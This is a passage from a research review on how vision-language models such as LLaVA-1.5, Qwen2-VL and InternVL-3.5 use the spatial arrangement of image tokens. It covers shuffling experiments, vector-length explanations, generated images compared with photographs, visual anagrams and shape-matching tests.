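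In another experiment, they removed the position information stored in the tokens but kept the tokens' order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B, which had answered every question correctly, fell to 60% on squares, 62% on other shapes and 43% on pictures of objects, where guessing gets 33%. Gemma-3-4b fell from 98% or 99% to between 54% and 64%. The language model can recover some of the layout from the order alone, apparently as a backup. Pixtral-12B was an exception. Its encoder seemed to contribute little positional information, and it scored only 55% to 63% even on the intact images.

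Shuffling the tokens does the reverse of this last experiment, removing the order but keeping the stored position. So even if Qwen2-VL answers left/right questions correctly after a shuffle, it might still be using the layout.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Cui and colleagues strengthened the position information stored in all the image tokens and checked whether this corrected wrong answers about left and right or above and below. With the strength chosen on separate examples, it corrected 32% to 38% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, while a random change of the same kind corrected 16% to 19%. For Gemma-3-4b on left/right questions, the figures were 22% and 17%, a difference of two out of 41 errors.

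None of these models is a LLaVA. The view that the encoder supplies most of the layout conflicts with the conclusion of Schaumlöffel and colleagues that the language model rebuilds it. Part of the conflict may come from the precision required, since their classifiers had to recover a token's exact row and column. Telling left from middle from right is much easier than telling row 11 from row 12, so tokens that have lost their exact position could still keep a rough one. The models may also differ in how they handle position.

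### LLaVA-1.5's small losses, compared with chance

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on four benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Original order | Shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Open questions about photographs | 78.2 | 77.35 | 0.85 |
| GQA | Questions about objects, their attributes and their relations | 61.36 | 58.62 | 2.74 |
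| POPE | Whether a given object is present | 87.3 | 87.10 | 0.20 |
| CV-Bench 2D | Counting and spatial relations | 56.59 | 56.26 | 0.33 |

According to *ZSPAPrune* (2025), POPE consists of yes/no questions balanced between present and absent objects, so guessing gets 50%. LLaVA-1.5 started 37 points above that, so its score had room to fall. But a model can detect a kettle without knowing where it is in the picture, so the result is what would be expected from aggregation and has little bearing on configuration.

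CV-Bench 2D asks about spatial relations directly, but its combined score doesn't show whether LLaVA-1.5 answered those questions better than chance. According to *Lost in the Slots* (2026), the benchmark has 788 counting questions and 600 questions about relations. If the counting questions have four options and the relation questions two, guessing would score about 36%, so LLaVA-1.5's 56.6% was roughly 20 points above chance. All of those points could have come from counting, because a model that got 62% of the counts right and guessed on every relation question would score about the same. Shuffling could not hurt that model's spatial reasoning, since it was already guessing.

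Chance level is of little use for VQAv2 and GQA because their answers are mostly free text. A no-image baseline would be the relevant comparison, but the paper doesn't give one. Still, the largest loss was on GQA, which is suggestive because GQA includes many questions about how objects relate.

Qi and colleagues also tried removing most of the spatial detail. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 with 256, 64, 16 and finally one image token, each made by averaging vectors from the projector's output. Even with one token, the largest drop in performance across GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D was 8.5%. An average doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so the one-token model received each image as a bag of tokens.

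Even a small loss can be a large share of the model's margin over chance. If the loss is in percentage points, it would be 23% of that margin on POPE and about 40% on CV-Bench 2D. Retraining also tests something different from shuffling. The new model could learn to work from an average, so its score shows how much of the benchmark can be solved without spatial detail, not how the original model used its 576 tokens. The researchers themselves say the benchmarks may be at fault, because they may not test spatial reasoning properly.

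### Do long image vectors drown out position?

Qi and colleagues think the tolerance of shuffling arises because image vectors are much longer than text vectors. On 5,000 photographs with captions, the image vectors entering LLaVA-1.5's language model had lengths between about 10 and 1,000, while the text vectors had lengths between about 0.3 and 1. *LatentLens* (2026) reports the same mismatch for all nine combinations of three encoders and three language models, often by a factor of ten to a hundred.

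The argument begins with the attention score of a query q and a key k, written in terms of their lengths and the angle φ between them:

score = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions. RoPE changes the angle but not the lengths. If image vectors are M times longer than text vectors, the argument goes, their keys are too, and their scores would swamp those of the text. To keep writing coherent sentences, the model must learn to push the image scores down, which leaves the image tokens with very small attention weights. The derivative of token j's weight αⱼ with respect to the angle is

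∂αⱼ/∂φ = αⱼ (∂sⱼ/∂φ − Σₖ αₖ ∂sₖ/∂φ),

where s is the score. It is proportional to the weight itself, so a tiny weight hardly responds to a change in position.

The weakest step is the claim that longer vectors produce longer keys. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, point out that models like LLaVA-1.5 are "pre-norm", meaning that each layer normalises its input vectors before computing anything from them. In its common form, the operation is

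RMSNorm(x) = x / √(‖x‖² / D) ⊙ g,

where D is the number of dimensions and g is a learned vector of scaling factors. Making x forty times longer multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by forty, so the result is unchanged. The extra length is gone before the layer computes a query or a key, and the scores cannot grow with M in the way the argument needs.

The last step is doubtful too. If an image token has a weight of 0.001 and moving it nearer to the question doubles that, the weight rises by only 0.001, but the token now counts for twice as much relative to the other image tokens. Telling places apart depends on how the image's share of attention is divided among its tokens, and a small share can be divided just as unevenly as a large one. The paper also calls φ the difference in positional angle, but in this formula φ depends on the tokens' content as well as their positions.

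Li and colleagues give a different explanation of why length might matter. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, and because of the normalisation, the size of the update doesn't depend on the vector's length. A long vector therefore turns less. In LLaVA-1.5, the average lengths are about 40 for image tokens and 1.08 for text tokens, so an update of length 1 at right angles would turn a text vector by 43 degrees but an image vector by only 1.4 degrees. On this account, the language model is slow to add new information to the image tokens, possibly including their positions. But in Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, the two kinds of vector change at about the same rate even though their lengths are 64 and 1.38. The mismatch in length therefore can't be enough on its own to make image tokens change more slowly.

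Both groups retrained models with shorter image vectors, and the results mostly improved. In Qi and colleagues' version, LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.3 points on CV-Bench 2D, 0.6 on both VQAv2 and GQA, and nothing on POPE. They also wrote 3,000 questions that a model cannot answer from general knowledge, about 500 simple drawings of two to six shapes. The overall score on these questions rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. Questions about the colour at a given place improved most, from 79.6% to 88.0%, while identifying shapes by their position relative to other shapes got slightly worse, from 34.4% to 32.8%. Adding features from the encoder's middle layers, where spatial detail is richer, raised the overall score to 64.8%, a larger gain than shortening the vectors gave and one unrelated to their length.

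Li and colleagues' results make it harder to attribute such gains to better use of position. When they shortened the image vectors in a model built on Llama-3.2, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 45.2% to 53.2%. MMLU contains no images, so the model's use of image layout can't explain that rise. If the vector-length explanation is right, the retrained model should lose more from a token shuffle than the original did. Qi and colleagues don't report testing this.

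### Naming survives and locating collapses

Schaumlöffel and colleagues gave the models two tasks on the same photographs. In the naming task, the model lists the objects it sees from a fixed set of categories, and gets credit if the target object is among them. In the locating task, it gives the coordinates of a box around the target object. The researchers scored a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover, and averaged the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Guessing would score close to zero. They shuffled either all the image tokens or only the ones that cover the object.

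| Task | Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | InternVL-3.5 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Naming | All | 62.4% | 67.0% | 81.2% |
| Naming | The object's | 58.4% | 65.2% | 83.2% |
| Locating | None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Locating | All | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Locating | The object's | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |

This is the clearest result in the literature on shuffling, because both tasks used the same models and photographs, and the baselines were far enough above zero for a loss to show. Naming still worked after shuffling, which also rules out the possibility that shuffled input simply confuses the language model. These models need the order of the tokens to give coordinates, but not to say what is in the picture.

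The small rises in naming scores for the two LLaVA models may not reflect better recognition, because the score counts correct names but doesn't penalise wrong ones. A model that listed more objects after an image was shuffled would appear to improve. When the researchers erased objects from photographs, the three models still listed the missing object in 27% to 45% of cases before the data were filtered. Counting how often the models name absent objects after shuffling would settle whether the rise is real.

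Shuffling only the object's own tokens made almost no difference to how well the LLaVA models located it. They still drew the right box around a cat when its ears were where its paws should be. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this "containerization", meaning that an object's tokens together mark out its extent, however they are arranged inside it. They write that locating "drops only slightly" under this shuffle, but for InternVL-3.5 it dropped by nearly half. This may be because InternVL-3.5 receives the object twice, in the overview and in the tiles. If the shuffle moved tokens between the two, it did more than rearrange the object's parts. Otherwise, the result suggests that InternVL-3.5 uses the arrangement within an object and LLaVA-1.5 doesn't.

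The researchers also made objects artificially larger by copying randomly chosen tokens from inside an object into a ring one or two tokens wide around it, so an eye might appear below a mouth. All three models predicted correspondingly larger boxes. A copied token keeps any position the encoder stored in it, which would be inside the object's original outline. Since the boxes grew anyway, the models must have been using the tokens' places in the sequence. In the Qwen2-VL experiment, the model followed the stored position instead. The two experiments used different tasks and different models, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

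InternVL-3.5 gets most of its information about layout from the overview, as the opening section described, but how much the overview and the tiles each help depends on the object's size. For small objects, under about 32 by 32 pixels, localisation performance fell by 64.8% without the overview tokens and by 54.3% without the tile tokens. For large ones, over 96 by 96 pixels, it fell by 26.1% without the overview tokens and rose by 6.5% without the tile tokens. The overview is a single unbroken grid, whereas a large object may be spread over several tiles, so the model has to piece its extent together from separate runs of tokens. That would explain why the tiles can make large objects harder to locate.

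### Encoders as a "bag of patches"

Xia, Wang and Li (2026) argue in *SDCD* that vision encoders themselves mostly don't use the arrangement of the patches. They say that encoders behave as a "bag of patches", recognising objects by local texture and making little use of geometry, and that this leads vision-language models to report objects that aren't there. For example, a pillow with a fur-like pattern may lead a model to mention a cat.

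To test encoders, Xia and colleagues shuffled the pixels of 500 random ImageNet photographs, in pieces of various sizes, and gave the results to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. They also tested how well CLIP matched shuffled pictures with their captions. Both models kept a good part of their accuracy, though the results are plotted as curves without exact numbers. They conclude that such encoders have largely become visual "bag-of-words" models.

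An ImageNet test can't establish that, because an encoder can identify a dog from a patch of fur and still represent the dog's shape in detail.

Their next experiment, by contrast, suggests that the model does not treat an image as a bag of patches. They asked a vision-language model whether a given object was in the picture, for 1,000 images, and compared its raw scores for "yes" and "no" before and after shuffling the pixels. When the object was present, the score for "yes" dropped sharply, close to the score for "no". A model that worked from a bag of patches should have kept answering "yes", because every patch was still there. When the object was absent, the score for "yes" rose and, on average, exceeded the score for "no".

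Xia and colleagues attribute the rise to texture, which they think the model relies on once the geometry is gone. But the two results together mean that after shuffling, the model's answer depended much less on whether the object was there. The same would happen if the model could no longer make out the picture and simply tended to say "yes". Asking the same questions without an image would separate the two explanations. The drop for real objects doesn't clearly show that the model uses configuration either, because the pieces in their main experiments with LLaVA-1.5 were only 14 pixels wide, the size of a single patch. Shuffling pieces that small destroys an object's parts as well as their arrangement.

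The paper uses the shuffled picture to correct the model's answers. At each step the method computes

corrected score = (1 + a) × score with the original − a × score with the shuffled picture,

which lowers any answer that remains strong without the layout. On POPE's easiest setting, with photographs from the COCO collection, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 82.9% to 85.9%. Much of the gain has another source, because the method also makes the model pay more attention to image tokens in general. With a set to zero, so that the shuffled picture has no influence, accuracy was already 84.6%.

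With pieces of 28 and 56 pixels, the full method reached only 83.8% and 82.8%, less than it achieved with no shuffled picture. Pieces this large presumably keep enough of a real object for the model to recognise it, so subtracting the shuffled picture's score removes correct evidence. If so, the model can recognise objects by aggregating parts a few patches wide, even in the wrong order, but does much less well with single patches.

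### Separate routes for recognition and relations

The split between naming and locating also appears inside the language model, where the most important attention heads for the two tasks are mostly different. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much each contributed to each task. The top ten for naming and the top ten for locating shared only two heads in LLaVA-1.5 and one in InternVL-3.5. Disabling the heads important for naming still impaired locating, which suggests that a model identifies an object before locating it.

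In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced how information gets from the image to the answer. They used pairs of images for which the same question has different answers, such as a photograph and its mirror image for a question about left and right. While Qwen3-VL-4B processed one image, they replaced its internal vectors for the words of the question, in every layer, with those from its run on the other image. This left the image tokens consistent with one answer and the question's tokens with the other.

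When naming an object, the model followed the image tokens in 97% of cases with photographs and in every case with simple drawings. When identifying the relation between two objects, it followed the question's tokens in 91% of cases with photographs and 98% with drawings. So the model reads an object's identity directly from the image tokens just before it answers, but it first gathers information about a relation in the question's tokens. In a simpler location task, where the model says whether an object is at the top, bottom, left or right, it took the direct route for drawings but went through the question's tokens for 90% of the photographs. The model used the image in all of these tasks, scoring between 56% and 100% with it and between 10% and 26% without it.

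This helps to explain the shuffling results, although Salazar and colleagues did not shuffle anything. If the model can identify the kettle from the kettle's own tokens, their position in the sequence doesn't matter. To answer that the kettle is left of the toaster, the model has to combine information about two groups of tokens, including where each one is.

The researchers also warn that removing a component can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does, which affects how robustness should be interpreted. When they stopped the last token before the answer from attending to the image, accuracy at naming objects did not fall, even though the earlier experiment had shown that naming normally uses that connection. The model had switched to the route through the question's tokens.

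The same objection applies to shuffling. A model that answers a question correctly with its tokens in random order does not need the order for that question, but it may still use the order when it is available. A failure is more informative, and the ability of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 to locate objects collapses when their tokens are shuffled. This shows that they do use the arrangement of tokens across the image, so the description "bag of tokens" fits how they name objects but not how they process images in general.

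It is much less certain whether the models use the arrangement of parts within an object. Token shuffling happens too late in the model's processing to test this for naming, and pixel shuffling tends to destroy the parts along with their arrangement. Visual anagrams, which are generated pictures whose pieces form a different object when rearranged, are designed to avoid damaging the parts.

The obvious way to test relations between objects is to shuffle the tokens of a model that answers such questions well. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 100% on Salazar and colleagues' drawings of two shapes and 25% without the image, so any loss would be easy to measure. If the score stayed near 100% after shuffling, that would mean the positions stored by the encoder are enough. If it fell to 25%, that would mean the language model depends on the order of the tokens.

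## Generated images compared with photographs, and images with rearranged parts

Visual anagrams and some other generated pictures can separate an object's parts from their arrangement. But if models did worse on generated pictures in general, their errors on these would reveal little about arrangement. Most studies since 2024 have found only modest differences in performance between generated images and photographs, although few compared images with the same content.

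### Scores on generated images and photographs

In *HaloQuest*, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) wrote questions meant to provoke hallucination, in which a model reports something the image doesn't support. Some of the questions falsely imply that an object is in the image. The photographs came from a public collection, and the generated images came from online galleries of pictures made with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Across models, scores on the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.97.

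A high correlation means that models which do well on one kind of image also do well on the other, but it would be just as high if every model lost ten points on generated images. The correlation is high partly because the models vary widely in ability, with scores on the generated images ranging from 7.4% to 74.7%. Without the three strongest models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), it is still about 0.92 among the other untuned models.

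Fourteen of the sixteen models did better on the generated images than on the photographs. BEiT-3 had the largest gap, scoring 41.2% against 26.3%. The higher scores may have nothing to do with how the images were made, because the two sets show different things. The generated images were popular pictures from a gallery, while the photographs began as a random sample.

More recent comparisons also lack matched test sets. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, collected answers from six small models to 750 questions about generated images and 750 about other images. At least one hallucinated word appeared in 58.0% of the answers about generated images and 56.1% of the rest. The mix of questions differed between the two halves, which could easily account for the two-point difference. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*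 (2026) reports lower scores on synthetic urban scenes than on photographs, with the models ranked in the same order, but the synthetic scenes didn't match the photographed ones.

*ODE* (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) compared models' performance on photographs from COCO (which many models have trained on), recent photographs from the internet, and images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Models did best on COCO, with little difference between the other two. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the COCO photographs in training. If so, part of any drop from COCO to generated images occurs because the generated images are less familiar, and it is fairer to compare generated images with recent photographs.

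Accuracy can differ far more than this between two sets of generated images. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 51.3% of questions about which objects were present in a set of images from Flux, and 94.3% in a set from Stable Diffusion. For CogVLM the gap was 51 points, while MiniGPT-4 scored almost the same on both. Tu and colleagues had also changed the objects in the pictures, so it is unclear how much the generator mattered. The answer key may also have contributed, because it is based on the objects in the prompt. If the prompt mentions a chair and the generator adds a table, a model that correctly reports the table could lose a point.

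### Generated copies of the same photographs

The best way to test whether synthetic origin matters is to generate an image with the same content as a photograph and ask the same questions about both. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, did this more carefully than the 2024 LLaVA study, which regenerated images from captions without checking the details needed to answer the questions. Gao's group captioned each photograph with GPT-4V, corrected the captions using human annotations, and generated several candidate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They discarded candidates in which a segmentation program found extra or missing objects, and kept those most similar to the original.

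On POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is present, LLaVA-1.5 scored about five points lower on the copies, with a drop from 90.0% to 84.4% on the easiest setting. Qwen-VL scored about eight points lower. The original LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl dropped by less than three points, but they were already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Gao and colleagues describe the effect as a tendency to hallucinate more on synthetic images. For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, that description is wrong. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so we can work out both kinds of error from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers:

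correct "yes" answers = (accuracy + share of "yes" − 50%) / 2.

On the easiest setting, the model correctly confirmed an object in 45.6% of all questions for the photographs and 39.8% for the copies. That amounts to 91% of the objects present in the photographs and 80% of those in the copies. Its false-alarm rate stayed at about 11%, so the whole loss came from missed objects. The two harder settings show the same pattern.

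That could happen if the generator drew some objects badly, or so small that the segmentation program detected them and LLaVA-1.5 did not. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old generator that accepts only short prompts. The photographs in POPE also come from COCO, so the model may have had an unfair advantage on the original photographs.

Hallucination did increase when the models described images freely. On AMBER, another benchmark, the share of objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned that were not in the image rose from 7.2% to 12.1%. Here too, if the generator added objects that the filter missed, the model would be penalised for mentioning them.

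Generated images can also be easier for models than the originals. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) made new versions of MMStar images, keeping the composition but changing a detail so that a different answer option became correct. A speed limit sign might show a new number. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.8% on the original images and 69.3% on the new ones. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 62.0% to 78.2%.

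These gains show that LLaVA-1.5 can pick out details in a generated picture when the picture shows them plainly. They don't show that models generally do better on generated images. GPT-4o wrote the prompts around the new answer, which made the relevant detail prominent, and people then removed any image whose answer was ambiguous.

The same study shows how much having seen the test images can inflate a model's score. Park and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the test for three rounds, and it then scored 99.0% on the original images and 56.0% on the new versions. This supports the suspicion about COCO, although models in ordinary use will have seen the test images less often.

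Whether an image is generated or photographed seems to matter very little for judgements that depend on the gist of a scene. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgements about pictured situations, compared its generated images with 1,000 photographs that had matching captions, and its main scores changed by 0.01 or less on a scale from zero to one. Images with matching captions show the same general situation but can differ in detail, so this result doesn't rule out an effect on questions about small objects.

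### Models that recognise generated images

Some newer models can detect that an image is generated, which could in principle influence their answers. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested this by comparing images with words in the shared space that encoders like CLIP use for pictures and text. The 2021 CLIP and the 2023 SigLIP placed generated images nearest to words for their content, such as "portrait". Encoders trained on recent web pages, including MetaCLIP 2, placed them nearest to "AI generated", probably because many generated images now appear online with captions that mention their source. Recent training data doesn't guarantee this result. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), SigLIP2 ranked "genuine" first for generated images.

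Complete vision-language models can also detect generated images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on real portraits and matched copies generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. But a model might detect that a portrait is generated without this changing its answers to other questions about the image.

A model might also have an advantage on images it generated itself. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro generated crowded scenes for questions about which attributes belong to which objects. It scored 47.7% on these questions, between GPT-5 at 49.7% and the largest InternVL-3.5 at 45.1%. This small pilot gives no sign of such an advantage.

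None of these studies combined a current generator with matched content and questions about visual details. The losses on content-matched copies were measured with models released in 2023 and an even older generator, so losses with today's models and generators are probably no larger. The measured losses are also much smaller than those in the next experiment, which used a generator to disguise what an image shows.

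### Same layout, different appearance

In *The Perceptual Observatory*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and 1,000 images of printed words. They made 15 versions of each with ordinary alterations such as blur and noise, and another 15 with the image generator Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, a program that makes the generator follow the layout of an existing picture. Each generated image shows a new scene, perhaps in a gothic or origami style, whose shapes still form the face or the word when seen as a whole.

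This is roughly the reverse of shuffling, because it keeps the large-scale arrangement but removes the skin, hair and ink that made up the original. A model that recognises images by their configuration should therefore cope fairly well, unlike one that relies on local appearance.

The models came from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL-3.5 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The grid pointing game is the easiest of the three tasks to interpret. The model sees an altered image and has to find the original in a two-by-two collage with three distractors. Guessing scores 25%, or 33% for a model that can tell a face from a word but otherwise guesses.

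| | Faces, original | Faces, blur or noise | Faces, repainted | Words, original | Words, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 98.3 | 98.7 | 48.4 | 87.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 84.8 | 84.4 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 71.5 | 68.6 | 31.4 | 69.0 | 38.5 |
| InternVL-3.5 (14B) | 98.5 | 97.9 | 47.1 | 71.3 | 43.6 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 87.6 | 100 | 80.0 |

Blur and noise barely lowered scores, but repainting cut the two best models' margin over guessing by about two thirds. Letting InternVL-3.5 reason before answering raised its score on the repainted faces only to 51.2%.

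The human scores help check whether repainting destroyed the evidence. People still found most of the faces and words, so the layout usually contained enough information, though only two people took part, on 100 samples from each set. The words are a more convincing test than the faces, because telling two similar faces apart takes fine detail that may not survive repainting, whereas a word remains readable as long as the rough shapes of its letters survive.

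The other two tasks have problems. In image matching, the model picks which of four candidates comes from a given original. InternVL-3.5 (8B) scored only 18.8% even when the right candidate was unaltered, so the task format may have been the problem. Qwen2.5-VL (7B) scored 78.2% with unaltered images but 10.0% with repainted faces, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It must have favoured the wrong candidates, probably because two of them were chosen to look like the original.

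In the third task, the model gets the original image with the coordinates of the eyes, nose and mouth, and has to give their coordinates in the altered version. Several models scored above 99% on unaltered faces, where people scored 95.7%, which suggests that the models copied the coordinates from the prompt. Copying should also have worked on the repainted faces, since the layout was the same, yet Qwen2.5-VL (7B) fell from 99.7% to 16.5%. The instructions allowed a model to return an empty list if it was not confident, so Qwen's low score may mean that it didn't find a face.

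Anvekar and colleagues blame the practice of enlarging the language model while keeping nearly the same vision encoder, but their tests can't confirm this because they didn't vary the encoder. The grid results show that layout alone is often not enough for these models when local appearance suggests something else. The models may still use layout when it agrees with local appearance.

### Same pieces, different layout

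In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures built from the same 16 squares in different arrangements. For example, the squares form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

They used a diffusion model, a kind of generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a prompt. At each step it estimated the noise twice, once for each animal:

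ε₁ = estimate(z, "wolf"), ε₂ = estimate(Π(z), "elephant"),

where z is the unfinished picture and Π moves its squares into the second order. The researchers then moved the second estimate back into the first order and added the two together:

ε = ε₁ + Π⁻¹(ε₂).

Removing this combined noise makes the picture look slightly more like a wolf when its squares are in the first order and slightly more like an elephant when they are in the second. By the end, each square forms part of both animals.

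The test has 72 pairs and nine possible animals. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs.

Random guessing scores 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored the order of the squares would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

Doshi's group tested 86 image-recognition networks. These are some of the results, with each network's accuracy at naming objects in ordinary ImageNet photographs for comparison:

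| Network | How it learned | ImageNet | Anagram pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | From category labels, seeing only small regions | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | From category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | From images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | From images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The standard ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP version have similar designs and ImageNet accuracy, but the SigLIP version got 56 of the 72 pairs right and the standard version got 17. The best networks came close to the score of human participants, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

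Moving the squares creates new edges where they meet, and a network might recognise an animal from those edges without using the whole picture. BagNet is a useful control because its windows of up to 33 pixels can straddle a join and detect such edges, yet it got at most four pairs right. The researchers also trimmed the outer 16 pixels of each picture, so the two pictures in a pair don't contain exactly the same material, but this difference evidently gave BagNet little help.

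However, a network may score low either because it ignores the arrangement or because it is bad at recognising animals in the black-paint style of these pictures. Part of SigLIP's lead could come from its training on captioned images from across the web, which include many paintings, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs.

A second analysis makes it unlikely that style explains everything. Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of different pictures. In the final layers of EVA-CLIP, which got 77.8% of the pairs right, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made from the same squares were no more similar than those of a wolf and an elephant made from different squares. In the final layers of ResNet-50, which got 16.7% right, pictures made from the same squares still had more similar representations. Across all the networks, those with higher anagram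 scores tended to be influenced less by the squares (a correlation of −0.70) and more by the animal (0.80).

### Limiting how far attention can reach

Doshi and colleagues restricted a transformer's attention in selected layers to find out how it combines image patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, and in the other, only to patches further away. The class token, which the network uses for its final answer, could always attend to everything.

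Restricting DINOv2's middle layers to nearby attention sharply lowered its anagram score, while the same restriction on early or late layers lowered it less. Allowing only distant attention hardly changed the score. The standard ViT-B/16 depended less on distant attention than DINOv2 did.

Each square in the anagrams is 64 pixels wide, or about four and a half of DINOv2's patches, and a reach of two steps covers nearly the same width, five patches. With attention limited to this reach, most patches could therefore attend only within their own square or close to its edge. The network could still process the parts but had trouble relating them to each other.

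The researchers conclude that distant attention is both necessary and sufficient for the score. Their evidence supports necessity well but does not establish sufficiency, because the unrestricted layers could still use nearby attention to recognise the parts.

### Anagrams and the "bag of patches" claim

Xia and colleagues argued that vision encoders behave like a "bag of patches", partly because a standard ViT-B/16 kept much of its accuracy on shuffled photographs. The anagram results suggest that this was a weak example to generalise from. SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 clearly use the arrangement of an image's parts, while a network with the ViT-B/16 design and ordinary category training uses it relatively little. Even that network got 17 pairs right, far more than a true bag of patches could.

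These networks could still tolerate shuffled photographs, because fur is enough to identify a dog but doesn't help with an anagram.

Anagrams show that an encoder relates parts to each other, but not that it tracks the position of every patch, because each square spans several patches and may contain a whole eye or paw.

Doshi's group tested only encoders and other image classifiers, not complete vision-language models. The result is still relevant to complete models such as LLaVA-OneVision, which has a SigLIP encoder. But a complete model can lose abilities that its encoder has, as LLaVA-1.5 did when naming objects. A high anagram score means that information about arrangement is probably available to the language model, but it doesn't show whether that information affects the answer.

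High-scoring networks also depended less on the background when naming an object. The correlation was 0.76 across the 86 networks, so using configuration and relying on scene context seem to be partial alternatives.

### Matching shapes in complete models

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested complete models, though with outlines instead of parts. Each image has four panels, and the model has to identify which of the last three contains the same shape as the first. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. A program extracts the shapes from photographs by picking out connected regions of similar brightness or colour. Most of the shapes don't resemble any particular object, so the model can't simply name them.

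The researchers then changed what filled the shape and what surrounded it, and in some tests rotated it. With a new texture both inside and outside, two panels with the same shape have almost nothing in common except the outline. These are the proportions correct for some of the models, with people at or near 100% throughout:

| Model | White on black, not rotated | Plain colours, rotated | New textures, not rotated | New textures, rotated | New textures, rotated, familiar objects |
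|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 94% | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | 78% | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91% | 90% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 94% | 87% | 67% | 61% | 63% |

All four models did much better than guessing even with new textures and rotation, which a model relying on texture could not do. An outline runs through many patches, so this is evidence that the models make some use of configuration. It isn't conclusive, because one distinctive spike or notch, which can fit within a few patches, may be enough to pick the right panel.

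The gap between the last two columns shows how much a familiar category helps. GPT-4o scored 12 points higher and Gemini 1.5 Pro 19 points higher when the outlines belonged to categories such as people, cars and chairs. Eppel and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on categories and on descriptions such as "ragged" or "bulky", and have limited access to the shape itself.

They tested this by having the model describe each panel separately in words, then having a second model choose an answer from the descriptions alone. On textured, rotated shapes, GPT-4o scored 77%, nearly the same as with the image. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 68%, ten points higher than with the image. So a few words capture about as much of the shape as the models normally use. Gemini's improvement also means that some of its errors with the image came from comparing the panels, not from failing to see the shapes.

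The other half of the study asked the models to match textures across different shapes, which they should have done very well if they relied mainly on texture. They came close to people at recognising materials in realistic three-dimensional scenes, but did substantially worse on abstract flat textures. Familiarity seems to matter more than whether the task involves shape or texture. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A small network trained only on this task got every question right, so the images contain enough information to solve it.

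### Written words and ink colour

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) used the Stroop task to study conflicting features of the same object. In this task, a person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. The researchers combined ten colour words with ten ink colours to make 100 images. In 90 of them, the word did not match the ink.

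On those 90 pictures, CLIP chose the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink colour only 20.0% of the time. SigLIP-2 scored 100% for the word and about 5% for the ink colour. Most of the six complete models also tended to give the written word when asked what colour the word was. LLaVA named only the ink colour in 54.4% of cases, and Kosmos-2 never did.

That question is ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, and the wording made a large difference. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink colour in 31.1% of cases when told to ignore the word, but in 60.0% when a shorter question just asked for the ink colour. Other wordings gave between 24% and 97%. The preference for words therefore depends on how the question is worded, at least in that model.

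The written word also had more weight than the ink colour in CLIP's internal representation of the images. Replacing the component for one word with that for another always moved the representation towards the new word, while the same replacement for ink colours worked in only 37% of cases.

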